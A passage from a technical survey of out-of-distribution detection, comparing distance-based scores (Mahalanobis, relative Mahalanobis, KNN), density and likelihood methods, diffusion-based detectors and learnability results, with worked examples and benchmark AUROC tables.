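Fitting the score requires only averages and a matrix inverse, not gradient descent. Lee and colleagues added new classes to a classifier by computing their means and updating the covariance, without retraining the network. The features still come from a network trained by gradient descent, so the score depends on what that network learned to represent.

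They also proposed two refinements. One slightly changes the input to reduce its distance to the nearest class, which requires backpropagation. The other adds up distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation examples. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as outliers, FPR95 with ID as the positive class was 67.5% for MSP and 45.5% for the basic Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis figure fell to 7.7% with the change to the input, 8.6% with the combination of layers and 3.6% with both, so most of the improvement was possible without backpropagation.

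### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The basic score often fails on near-OOD inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, investigated why by splitting the squared distance into one contribution for each principal direction of the covariance:

MD = Σ l(d)²/λ(d)

Here l(d) is the input's displacement from the class mean along direction d, and λ(d) is the variance in that direction. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the two datasets differed clearly in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The datasets looked alike in the remaining directions, but the terms for those directions made up so much of the sum that they obscured the difference.

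Ren and colleagues therefore subtract a second distance:

RMD(c) = MD(c) − MD(0)

MD(0) is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class. The OOD score is the smallest RMD over the classes.

Suppose two equally common classes are centered at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and both features have a variance of 1 within each class. The single Gaussian is centered at (0, 0), with variances of 10 and 1. An outlier at (0, 0) and an ID input at (3, 3) both have a squared distance of 9 from the nearest class, so the basic score can't separate them. Their squared distances from the single Gaussian are 0 and 9.9. Subtracting these from 9 gives relative scores of 9 and −0.9, so the outlier now has the higher score.

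The subtraction can also make the relative score miss an input that is extreme in a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes. For example, an input at (3, 30) gets the same relative score of −0.9, because the contributions of the second feature cancel.

Apart from constants, the relative score is the log of a likelihood ratio. It resembles the theoretically best score, p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x), but uses the Gaussian for the whole dataset in place of the unknown density of the outliers.

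Relative Mahalanobis raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% in the CIFAR-100 test and from 53.1% to 69.0% on a genomics benchmark. MSP, a much simpler detector, reached 80.1% and 66.5% on the same tests, so relative Mahalanobis had only a small advantage over it. With a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the basic Mahalanobis score reached 94.4% and the relative score 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

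The relative score was also more stable during training. The ordinary Mahalanobis score can get worse as the classifier becomes more accurate. Between steps 50,000 and 500,000 on the genomics data, the network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, but the ordinary score's AUROC fell from 66% to 53%. The relative score's AUROC rose with accuracy.

### Distance to the nearest training inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses a k-nearest-neighbor (KNN) score, which needs no Gaussian model. The detector scales each feature vector to length one, then uses the Euclidean distance from a new input to its k-th nearest stored training vector as the OOD score. If the smallest distances are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the score is 0.2 with k = 1 and 0.8 with k = 3. A larger k prevents a single unusual training example from giving an outlier a low score.

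To set the threshold, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the score for each of the n training inputs, sorts the scores in ascending order and takes the one at position n(1 − α), where α is the accepted false-alarm rate. With 50,000 training inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 47,500th score. Each training input should be compared only with the others, because its distance to itself is zero. New ID inputs can still lie farther from the training data than the training inputs lie from one another, which may push the real false-alarm rate above α, so it is safer to set the threshold using held-out ID data.

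Scaling discards the length of the feature vector, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that scaling also helps the Mahalanobis score, improving detection consistently across 44 networks. Without scaling, the lengths often vary in ways that don't fit the Gaussian model.

The main drawback of the KNN score is that it requires storing the training features and searching them for every input. The Mahalanobis score needs only the class means and one matrix.

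### No detector wins on every benchmark

The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC from the OpenOOD v1.5 tests by Zhang and colleagues. The tests used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other three datasets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% / 89.7% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
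| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 80.2% / 82.9% | 82.6% / 88.1% | 77.0% / 86.4% |
| KNN | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |

On near-OOD inputs for ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis score was barely better than chance. The version that combines several layers did worse, with an AUROC of 49.7%. On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, that version reached only 60.4%, although Lee and colleagues had reported over 98% for it on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Zhang and colleagues list Lee and colleagues among those who tuned detectors on test data, which may explain part of the difference.

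Relative Mahalanobis avoids most of these failures, but its near-OOD results are close to those of MSP on three of the four benchmarks. KNN had the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 among detectors that leave the network's training unchanged, but scored five points below MSP on ImageNet-1K. The activation-shaping detector ASH was weak on CIFAR-10 and strong on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no single method consistently outperforms the others and that the ranking can change considerably between datasets.

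Müller and Hein describe Mahalanobis scores as among the most effective at ImageNet scale, but say their performance varies widely between networks. The 55.4% comes from one ResNet-50, so it doesn't show that the method fails on ImageNet in general. An average over benchmarks is a poor guide to how well a detector will work in a particular system. The detector needs to be tested on that system's own network, with outliers like those the system is likely to meet.

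### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers solve the wrong problem. They measured two ways that distance scores fail. The features of ID and OOD inputs may be indistinguishable, so no distance can separate them. Or the features may differ in a useful way, but the score gives too much weight to irrelevant features.

To measure the overlap, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ID features from OOD features using labeled examples of both, which a real detector wouldn't have. They did this with three outlier sets and four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, then tested the oracle on new images from the same sets. It still confused many ID and OOD images on the harder sets. They call the gap between its AUROC and 100% "irreducible error". That term is slightly too strong, because the oracle's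 boundary is flat, and a curved one might separate some of the remaining images.

A smaller experiment shows how features come to overlap. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from ID images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

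For irrelevant features, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to ID and OOD features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

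A deployed detector can't select directions this way, because the selection uses the outliers. The selected directions also don't transfer to other outlier datasets. On one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on Textures and on the plants and animals of iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis is meant to remove irrelevant features using only ID data, but on the transformers it improved detection on ImageNet-OOD little or not at all.

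Li and colleagues replaced the covariance of ResNet-50 features in steps with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. At each step, the Gaussian model fitted new ID data less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. On CIFAR-10, however, Lee and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis distance did better than Euclidean distance. A covariance that describes the training data accurately is therefore not always the best one for detection.

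### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

Dividing by the variance can also hide conspicuous outliers. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that many detectors work better on foreign objects whose color resembles that of the image region the classifier normally relies on. The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

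One study tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks drawn from skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial inspection. One classifier was trained to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, which are reddish, on images without ink, rulers or color charts. The OOD images contained ink marks or color charts. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. For KNN, AUROC fell from about 86% for red ink to 70% for green, purple and black ink.

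On the real skin images, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points from similar to dissimilar colors for feature-based detectors, and by 1.5 points for confidence-based ones. Confidence-based detectors can still perform worse overall. On the color charts, the feature-based detector KNN scored 91.3% for similar colors and 90.6% for dissimilar ones, while the confidence-based detector MSP stayed below 60% for both.

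Two experiments suggest that color itself causes the difference. Anthony and colleagues digitally recolored the charts, and most detectors again did worse when the colors differed from those of the lesions. They also trained a classifier on chest X-rays, in which the heart appears bright, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, the score detected dark squares better.

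Their explanation is that color changes tend to shift the features along directions in which the training data varies a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives such shifts little weight, just as it gives point A in the earlier example a low score. The evidence for this explanation is moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.47 between a direction's variance and its sensitivity to color.

Anthony and colleagues used color charts to find the five most color-sensitive directions in the features. Removing them narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors, and this also worked on ink. However, the correction requires examples of foreign objects in different colors, so it can't prepare a detector for an unanticipated kind of outlier. Varying the colors during training was less reliable, and a strong version lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

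The missed images matter because purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. The industrial results are weaker evidence because the two test sets contained only 16 and 18 images with ink.

### Combining features and confidence

If distances and confidence fail on different inputs, a hybrid score that uses both could catch more outliers. Li and colleagues tested this by adding rescaled Mahalanobis and MSP scores. The sum improved detection of Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate hybrid, combines the logits with a measure of how far the features fall outside the main directions of the training data. In the OpenOOD tests on ImageNet-1K, its AUROC was 92.7% on far-OOD inputs but 72.1% on near-OOD inputs, lower than MSP's. A hybrid can't recover information missing from the features,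 because the logits are also computed from the features.

A newer hybrid has had more consistent results. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much an input would add to the diversity of the training data. Their measure, the Vendi Score, is roughly the number of distinct items in a collection. One version is:

VS = 1 / Σ K(i, j)²

Here K(i, j) is the similarity between items i and j, divided by the number of items. For two identical items, all four entries of K are 0.5 and the Vendi Score is 1. For two completely dissimilar items, two entries are 0.5, the other two are 0, and the score is 2. An input's novelty relative to a class is how much the log of the class's Vendi Score increases when the input is added to the class.

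Pasarkar and Dieng make this fast by keeping only the leading direction of each class. Novelty then depends on the angle between that direction and the input's features, so the practical version is close to a simple distance score. The detector weights each class's novelty by the class's size and a power of its predicted probability. Like relative Mahalanobis, it can also subtract a score for the whole dataset.

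They compared it with 11 other detectors on the OpenOOD datasets. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all outlier sets. The ImageNet-1K column is also averaged over a ResNet-50 and two transformers. The relative Mahalanobis score uses features scaled to length one.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8% | 78.6% | 81.7% |
| KNN | 92.2% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
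| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled features | 91.4% | 81.6% | 86.8% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 93.1% | 82.3% | 88.5% |

Much of the Vendi Novelty Score's lead on ImageNet-1K seems to come from its use of class probabilities. When Pasarkar and Dieng also weighted the relative Mahalanobis score by class probability, its average rose to 88.3%, and it beat the Vendi Novelty Score on one of the two transformers. Activation-shaping methods beat the Vendi Novelty Score on the ResNet-50.

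Its practical advantages are clearer. With only 1% of the training data, its average AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 89.0%, about the same as with all of it. On the ResNet-50, classification and detection together took 0.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 65 for relative Mahalanobis. A faster implementation of relative Mahalanobis might narrow that gap. Because the classes share a covariance, a program can transform the features once and then compute ordinary Euclidean distances to the class means.

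Pasarkar and Dieng chose the Vendi Novelty Score's three settings using images of random noise as stand-in outliers. They acknowledge that such images may not represent what a deployed system encounters.

### Larger models

Larger networks with broader training tend to learn more features, including some that happen to distinguish outliers. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, up to a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Even for that network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best of six detectors (Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, ViM and three confidence scores) performed well below the oracle. Choosing the right feature directions would have closed much of that gap, so irrelevant features remain a problem at this scale.

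In a wider comparison of 54 networks, the AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-OOD rose roughly in line with classification accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that level, the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger dataset that ImageNet-OOD's images come from, so part of their advantage may come from having already trained on the images treated as outliers.

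### A trained class labeled as an outlier

Familiar outliers can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this while checking a detector for scanned documents. The detector switches off random parts of a transformer 25 times and uses 77 numbers to summarize how the transformer's features respond. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance between those numbers and the ones for ID documents.

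On a near-OOD test from the Tobacco collection, with memos as the outliers, the detector's AUROC was 32.6%. This is far below chance, so the detector usually rated the memos as more familiar than the ID documents. The ordinary Mahalanobis and KNN scores on the network's features reached only 55.5% and 63.4%, although a linear classifier trained with labels separated the memos perfectly.

The cause was a mistake in the test. The network had been trained to recognize memos, and the detector's reference data included the training memos. The detector therefore correctly treated memos as familiar, but the test counted this as an error. Including memos in the reference data would by itself suggest an AUROC near 50%, so the memos were probably also closer to the center of that data than most documents were.

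Balachandran corrected the test in two ways. The first was to replace the memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen. This raised AUROC to 93.6% without retraining. The second, stricter check was to remove the memos from the training data and retrain the network five times, which gave an AUROC of 91.1% on memos.

| Memos as outliers | 77-number detector | Mahalanobis on features | KNN on features | Linear classifier with labels |
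|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos in the training data | 32.6% | 55.5% | 63.4% | 100.0% |
| Memos removed, network retrained | 91.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 98.5% |

Three other document classes, each removed in the same way, gave AUROCs between 82% and 89%. Balachandran trained 20 document models and 15 models of newsgroup posts in total. Most results were normal once the outlier class was absent, but posts about Macintosh hardware remained very hard to detect. On these posts, the three detectors had AUROCs between 51% and 60%, and the classifier with labels had 88%. Some poor near-OOD results therefore occur even when the outlier class is absent.

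The corrected tests also showed that the 77-number detector beat the ordinary Mahalanobis score in only two of twelve settings, once by less than a percentage point and once when both were near chance. Balachandran attributes this partly to dividing by variance, which gives a lot of weight to directions that contain almost none of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. Moving the covariance toward the identity matrix raised AUROC in most settings, by up to eight points, as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

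Balachandran also withdrew an earlier claim that the gap between detectors and the classifier with labels grows as outliers become more similar to the training data. The argument was circular because the original measure of similarity was a detector's score. With an independent measure, the correlation fell from −0.79 to −0.04.

Balachandran's rule tests for this kind of leak by comparing the detectors to the classifier with labels. It marks a benchmark as suspect if the classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the better of the Mahalanobis and KNN scores is below 65%. On four image networks, the rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. Both misses involved cats in CIFAR-10. The false alarm came from a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, a pair that is hard to separate even without a leak.

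A second check is to remove the suspect class from the detector's reference data and see whether detection recovers. In the 20 matched settings, the better of the two scores ranged from 25% to 78% with the class included and from 81% to 100% with it removed. This check needs no retraining, but it can overstate how well a detector would handle a new class, because the network has still learned to recognize the removed one.

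Balachandran applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of image datasets. It marked only the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair, which again had no leak, so the mistake doesn't seem to be built into the usual image benchmarks. But the rule isn't sensitive enough to prove that a benchmark is clean, since it detected the original memo leak in only two of five runs when applied to the network's features.

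## Detectors that estimate the density of the data

A density-based detector uses a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training inputs and needs no class labels. The model assigns each new input a likelihood, and a simple test flags inputs with low likelihoods. This test can fail badly on images because some generative models assign higher likelihoods to outliers than to their training data.

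### How a model assigns a likelihood

A normalizing flow is a generative model built from an invertible function f, which turns an input x into a vector z of the same size. Training adjusts f until the training data, once transformed, resemble draws from a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of any input:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

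The last term, called the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Suppose one-dimensional data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and f(x) = x/2. An input of 2 becomes z = 1, where the standard Gaussian has a density of 0.242. Because f halves all distances, the volume term multiplies that density by 0.5, so the density at x = 2 is 0.121.

Real flows stack many layers, each designed to make its volume term easy to compute. Training a flow requires gradients, but scoring an input takes only a forward pass. Other generative models compute a likelihood differently. PixelCNN, for example, predicts each pixel from the earlier ones and multiplies the probabilities.

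Researchers usually report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. This figure is also roughly the number of bits per value that an ideal compressor based on the model would need to store the image. The corresponding measure for text is perplexity.

### House numbers and the CIFAR-10 model

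Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10. It needed an average of 3.464 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 for SVHN's images of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so Glow needed about 3,300 fewer bits per SVHN image, which means it assigned the outliers a higher density on average.

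PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder had the same problem, as did Glow when trained on ImageNet or on the celebrity faces of CelebA. But a Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single color had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference.

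The volume term was higher for house numbers, but it doesn't fully explain their higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, and the house numbers still had higher likelihoods. Their explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the color channel. Its images therefore lie closer to the average image, where the model's density is high. Moving the pixels of any image toward middle gray also raised its likelihood. The calculation behind this explanation is a rough approximation around the average image, and its main result applies only to flows with a constant volume term.

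### Density and typicality

A model can assign a high density to an input that it would almost never produce. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from it (the standard deviation of the distance is 0.7). The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at that distance, but the region near the origin has so little volume that samples almost never fall there. Halving the radius of a 1,000-dimensional ball divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

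In a follow-up paper, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. For a batch of inputs, their test computes:

ε = | average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training data |

In the Gaussian example, ε is typically about 22 for a single sample but 500 for the origin, so the origin now looks very suspicious. To set the threshold, the test draws many random batches from held-out ID data and computes ε for each.

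With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test detected 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all SVHN batches of ten. The test is less useful when a detector must evaluate inputs one at a time, or when a single outlier arrives among ordinary inputs.

The test also fails if the ID and OOD data have nearly the same likelihoods. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images and faces overlapped so closely that ε was lower for CIFAR images than for new faces. Results also depended on the model. With FashionMNIST's clothing images as training data and NotMNIST's letters as outliers, the test caught all batches of 25 images for Glow but only 1% for PixelCNN.

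Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that typicality depends on what one chooses to measure. In the Gaussian example, the average of a sample's 1,000 coordinates is almost always close to 0. The origin is therefore typical by this measure, although its distance from the center makes it extremely atypical. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at a typical distance of 31.6, but its average of 1 is more than 30 standard deviations from the expected value.

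### What the ID density leaves out

A generative model trained on ID data estimates only the denominator of the best possible OOD score, p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x). Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that even a perfect estimate of the denominator may not be enough. The ID data follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow N(2, 1).

The inputs −2 and 2 have the same in-distribution (ID) density, so a density detector gives them the same score. The ratio of the outlier density to the ID density is e^(2x − 2), which is 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2. Only the second input is likely to be an outlier.

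A detector that uses the true ID density ranks inputs by their distance from 0. A random OOD input is farther from 0 than a random ID input exactly when the difference and the sum of the two have the same sign. Both the difference and the sum follow N(2, 2), and they are independent. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, each is positive with probability Φ(√2) = 0.921. This gives:

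AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855

Now suppose the model wrongly places the mean of the ID data at μ instead of 0.

| Model of the ID data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct, μ = 0 | 85.5% |
| Wrong, μ = −1 | 91.9% |
| Very wrong, μ → −∞ | 92.1% |

As μ moves toward minus infinity, the model ranks inputs by x itself, with higher values more suspicious. The ratio gives the same ranking, so a very poor model of the data reaches the best possible AUROC. It succeeds only because its mean is shifted away from the outliers. If the OOD data followed N(−2, 1) instead, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the correct model would still reach 85.5%, so the example isn't a reason to prefer bad models. The density p(x) alone doesn't determine the ratio, because the ratio also depends on where the outliers are.

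Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) proved in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that low density is the best possible test if the outliers are spread evenly over the input space, because the numerator of the ratio is then constant. For images, evenly spread outliers would be pure random noise, which is very different from pictures of house numbers. Generative models do detect noise almost perfectly.

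Whether data are evenly spread also depends on how they are encoded. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If a program stores x² instead, their densities become 5 and 0.56. The ratio of two densities at the same input doesn't change, because the new encoding multiplies both by the same factor.

A generative model can also capture details irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the data and each cat breed 5%. An accurate model of the breeds would rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, but this difference doesn't help detect out-of-distribution images such as airplanes. Modeling features instead of pixels can remove some of this detail. Järve and colleagues, for example, trained a generative model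 on the features of a ResNet-18. Such a detector has the same blind spots as other feature-based detectors.

For these reasons, a better density model isn't always a better detector. Li and colleagues trained flows of various sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The weakest models detected outliers poorly, but AUROC eventually fell as the models assigned higher likelihood to new faces. Their covariance experiment showed the same conflict between density estimation and detection for the Mahalanobis score.

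### Likelihood ratios and the compressor correction

A likelihood-ratio method from 2019 fills in the missing numerator with a second generative model, trained on randomly altered copies of the training images. The alterations destroy the objects but keep general properties such as an empty background, so comparing the two models' likelihoods should cancel the background's effect. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, list the method's reported AUROC as 91.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They note that it needs extra training and two further settings, and that both models must capture the background equally well.

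Their own method replaces the second model with a lossless image compressor, such as PNG. They had noticed that generative models give simple images high likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed size was between −0.90 and −0.96. When they progressively simplified random noise images by averaging neighboring pixels, the likelihood rose at every step.

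The corrected score subtracts the compressed size from the model's own figure:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and L(x) is the length of the compressed file divided by the number of values in the image. Suppose a house number takes 2.4 bits under the model and 2.0 in the compressed file, while a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.4 and 4.0. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its corrected score is 0.4 and the photograph's is −0.6, so the house number is now more suspicious.

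This is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that uses L bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2^(−L) and so acts as a general model of all images. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) interprets the file length as an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce the image.

The table gives AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, using a compressor called FLIF.

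| Images compared with the training set | Likelihood alone | With compressor correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| CelebA | 62.1% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| New CIFAR-10 images (ID) | 56.4% | 61.8% |

The correction works very well on simple images and much less well on CIFAR-100. Even the 73.6% score is inflated, because Serrà and colleagues compared outliers with images that the model had trained on. New CIFAR-10 images, which should score 50%, scored 61.8% in the same comparison, so part of the CIFAR-100 score comes from separating new images from training images. With PixelCNN++ in place of Glow, the score was 53.5% on CIFAR-100 and 51.4% on new CIFAR-10 images. Some CIFAR-100 classes also overlap with CIFAR-10 classes, which makes the test harder.

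The choice of compressor can matter a lot. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on handwritten digits was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, JPEG2000 was the best of the three on SVHN.

The compressor needs no training and has no useful gradient, but it can't reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs by itself. Flagging images with large compressed files gave an AUROC of 7.7% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, which is about as bad as likelihood alone. Flagging small files instead would detect the SVHN images but would rank random noise as the most familiar input. The correction depends on comparing the compressed file size with the likelihood from a generative model, which is trained by gradient descent.

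### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to its training images. To detect outliers with such a model, researchers usually add noise to an input, let the model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. This method assumes that the model reconstructs inputs more accurately when they resemble its training data. Li and colleagues found that a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet often accurately reconstructed pictures of textures that were not in its training data. The model's training loss, used as an OOD score, failed badly at detecting these textures, though it worked reasonably well on the plants and animals of iNaturalist.

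Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain this failure by splitting the difference in average reconstruction error into two parts:

error on OOD − error on ID = B + M

B is how much harder the OOD inputs are to denoise, even for a model trained on them. M is the extra error from using a model trained on ID data instead, and it can't be negative. If the outliers are smooth, simple images, B might be −5 and M only 3. The outliers then have the lower error, so the detector treats them as more familiar.

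Suppose every ID input is either −1 or 1, and every OOD input is 0. If an input is so noisy that the model can't tell whether it started as −1 or 1, the model's best guess is close to 0. Its squared error is then about 1 for ID inputs and 0 for OOD inputs. The model's uncertainty can still help distinguish them. With less noise, a noisy OOD input usually lands near 0, where −1 and 1 are both plausible, while a noisy ID input tends to land nearer one of them.

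Several recent detectors measure this uncertainty or related quantities. *EigenScore* (2025) measures how widely the possible clean images vary by adding up the largest eigenvalues of their covariance. *SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) combines the slope and curvature of the estimated log density into one number, then flags inputs whose number is unusual for ID data. Its simplest form needs one forward pass and one derivative calculation.

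DUO combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the network's internal features. It shifts the noisy input slightly back and forth along 32 random directions and measures how much the features change. Scoring needs no backpropagation because it uses differences between forward passes instead of derivatives. Javid and colleagues choose which layer to measure by using rotated and flipped ID images as stand-in outliers.

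They compared these methods on 12 pairs of datasets. The table gives AUROC for three pairs, with the ID dataset first, and the average over all 12.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CelebA | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 54.5% | 55.8% | 48.4% | 58.4% |
| Diffusion likelihood with compressor correction | 54.0% | 55.2% | 46.6% | 57.6% |
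| Typicality test | 71.4% | 55.8% | 46.4% | 70.1% |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 94.4% | 61.8% | 49.6% | 81.7% |
| SCOPED | 65.8% | 55.3% | 82.1% | 75.6% |
| EigenScore | 81.0% | 88.0% | 42.7% | 83.8% |
| DUO | 98.6% | 87.6% | 54.4% | 89.7% |

DUO had the best average, but it was close to chance at detecting celebrity faces with a model trained on CIFAR-100. The compressor correction, which had raised Glow's AUROC on SVHN to 95%, didn't help the diffusion model, so it isn't a general fix for likelihood scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) likewise describes exact diffusion likelihoods as having the same limitations as other likelihood scores.

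WAIC, another repair, combines the likelihoods of several generative models. Its original paper reported an AUROC of 100% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but Nalisnick and colleagues couldn't reproduce WAIC's reported performance, and Javid and colleagues measured 76.0% on that pair.

The diffusion detectors vary widely in speed. On one A100 graphics processor, DUO took 0.28 seconds per image, EigenScore took 9.48 seconds, and LMD, an older method based on reconstruction, took 191 seconds. Even DUO requires 197 network evaluations per image, compared with one for maximum softmax probability.

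Diffusion detectors can be useful where there are no class labels. For example, *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses the error after a single denoising step as its detection score in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past behavior. The same score matched or beat five older methods on three anomaly-detection benchmarks.

### When ID data are enough

The failures so far concern particular detectors. In 2022, Fang and colleagues used learning theory to study whether any method could learn to detect outliers from ID examples alone, and their answers were largely pessimistic. For instance, no detector can be perfect if the ID and OOD distributions overlap. They also proved that detection can be impossible even without overlap, at least when the learner must choose from a limited class of detectors.

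*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended these results by separating two meanings of "learnable". In both, the learner knows which pairs of ID and OOD distributions are possible, but not which pair it faces. Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of training examples is enough for every possible pair. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always finds a good detector given enough examples, but no single number is enough for every pair.

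| What the learner may assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions don't overlap | No | No |
| The regions are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if the size of the ID region also has a known limit |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes smoothly at a known maximum rate | Yes | Only if the size of the ID region also has a known limit |
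| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ID region, and an ID distribution that has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

A "no" means that no method works for every pair the assumption allows. Good detectors may still be learnable for many of those pairs.

Suppose the ID data are drawn from a million different numbers and the training set contains a hundred of them. The outliers could all be copies of one number that isn't in the training set. A detector that accepts numbers outside the training set may miss every outlier, but one that rejects them will flag nearly all new ID inputs. More examples don't fully solve this, because there is no way to tell from the examples whether they include every ID number.

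Garov and Chaudhuri proved that no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping pairs, where α is the share of test inputs that are OOD. If α is 10%, this limit is 9%, while a detector that accepts every input has an error of 10%. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that uniform learning is possible with any sufficiently simple class of detectors that contains a perfect one.

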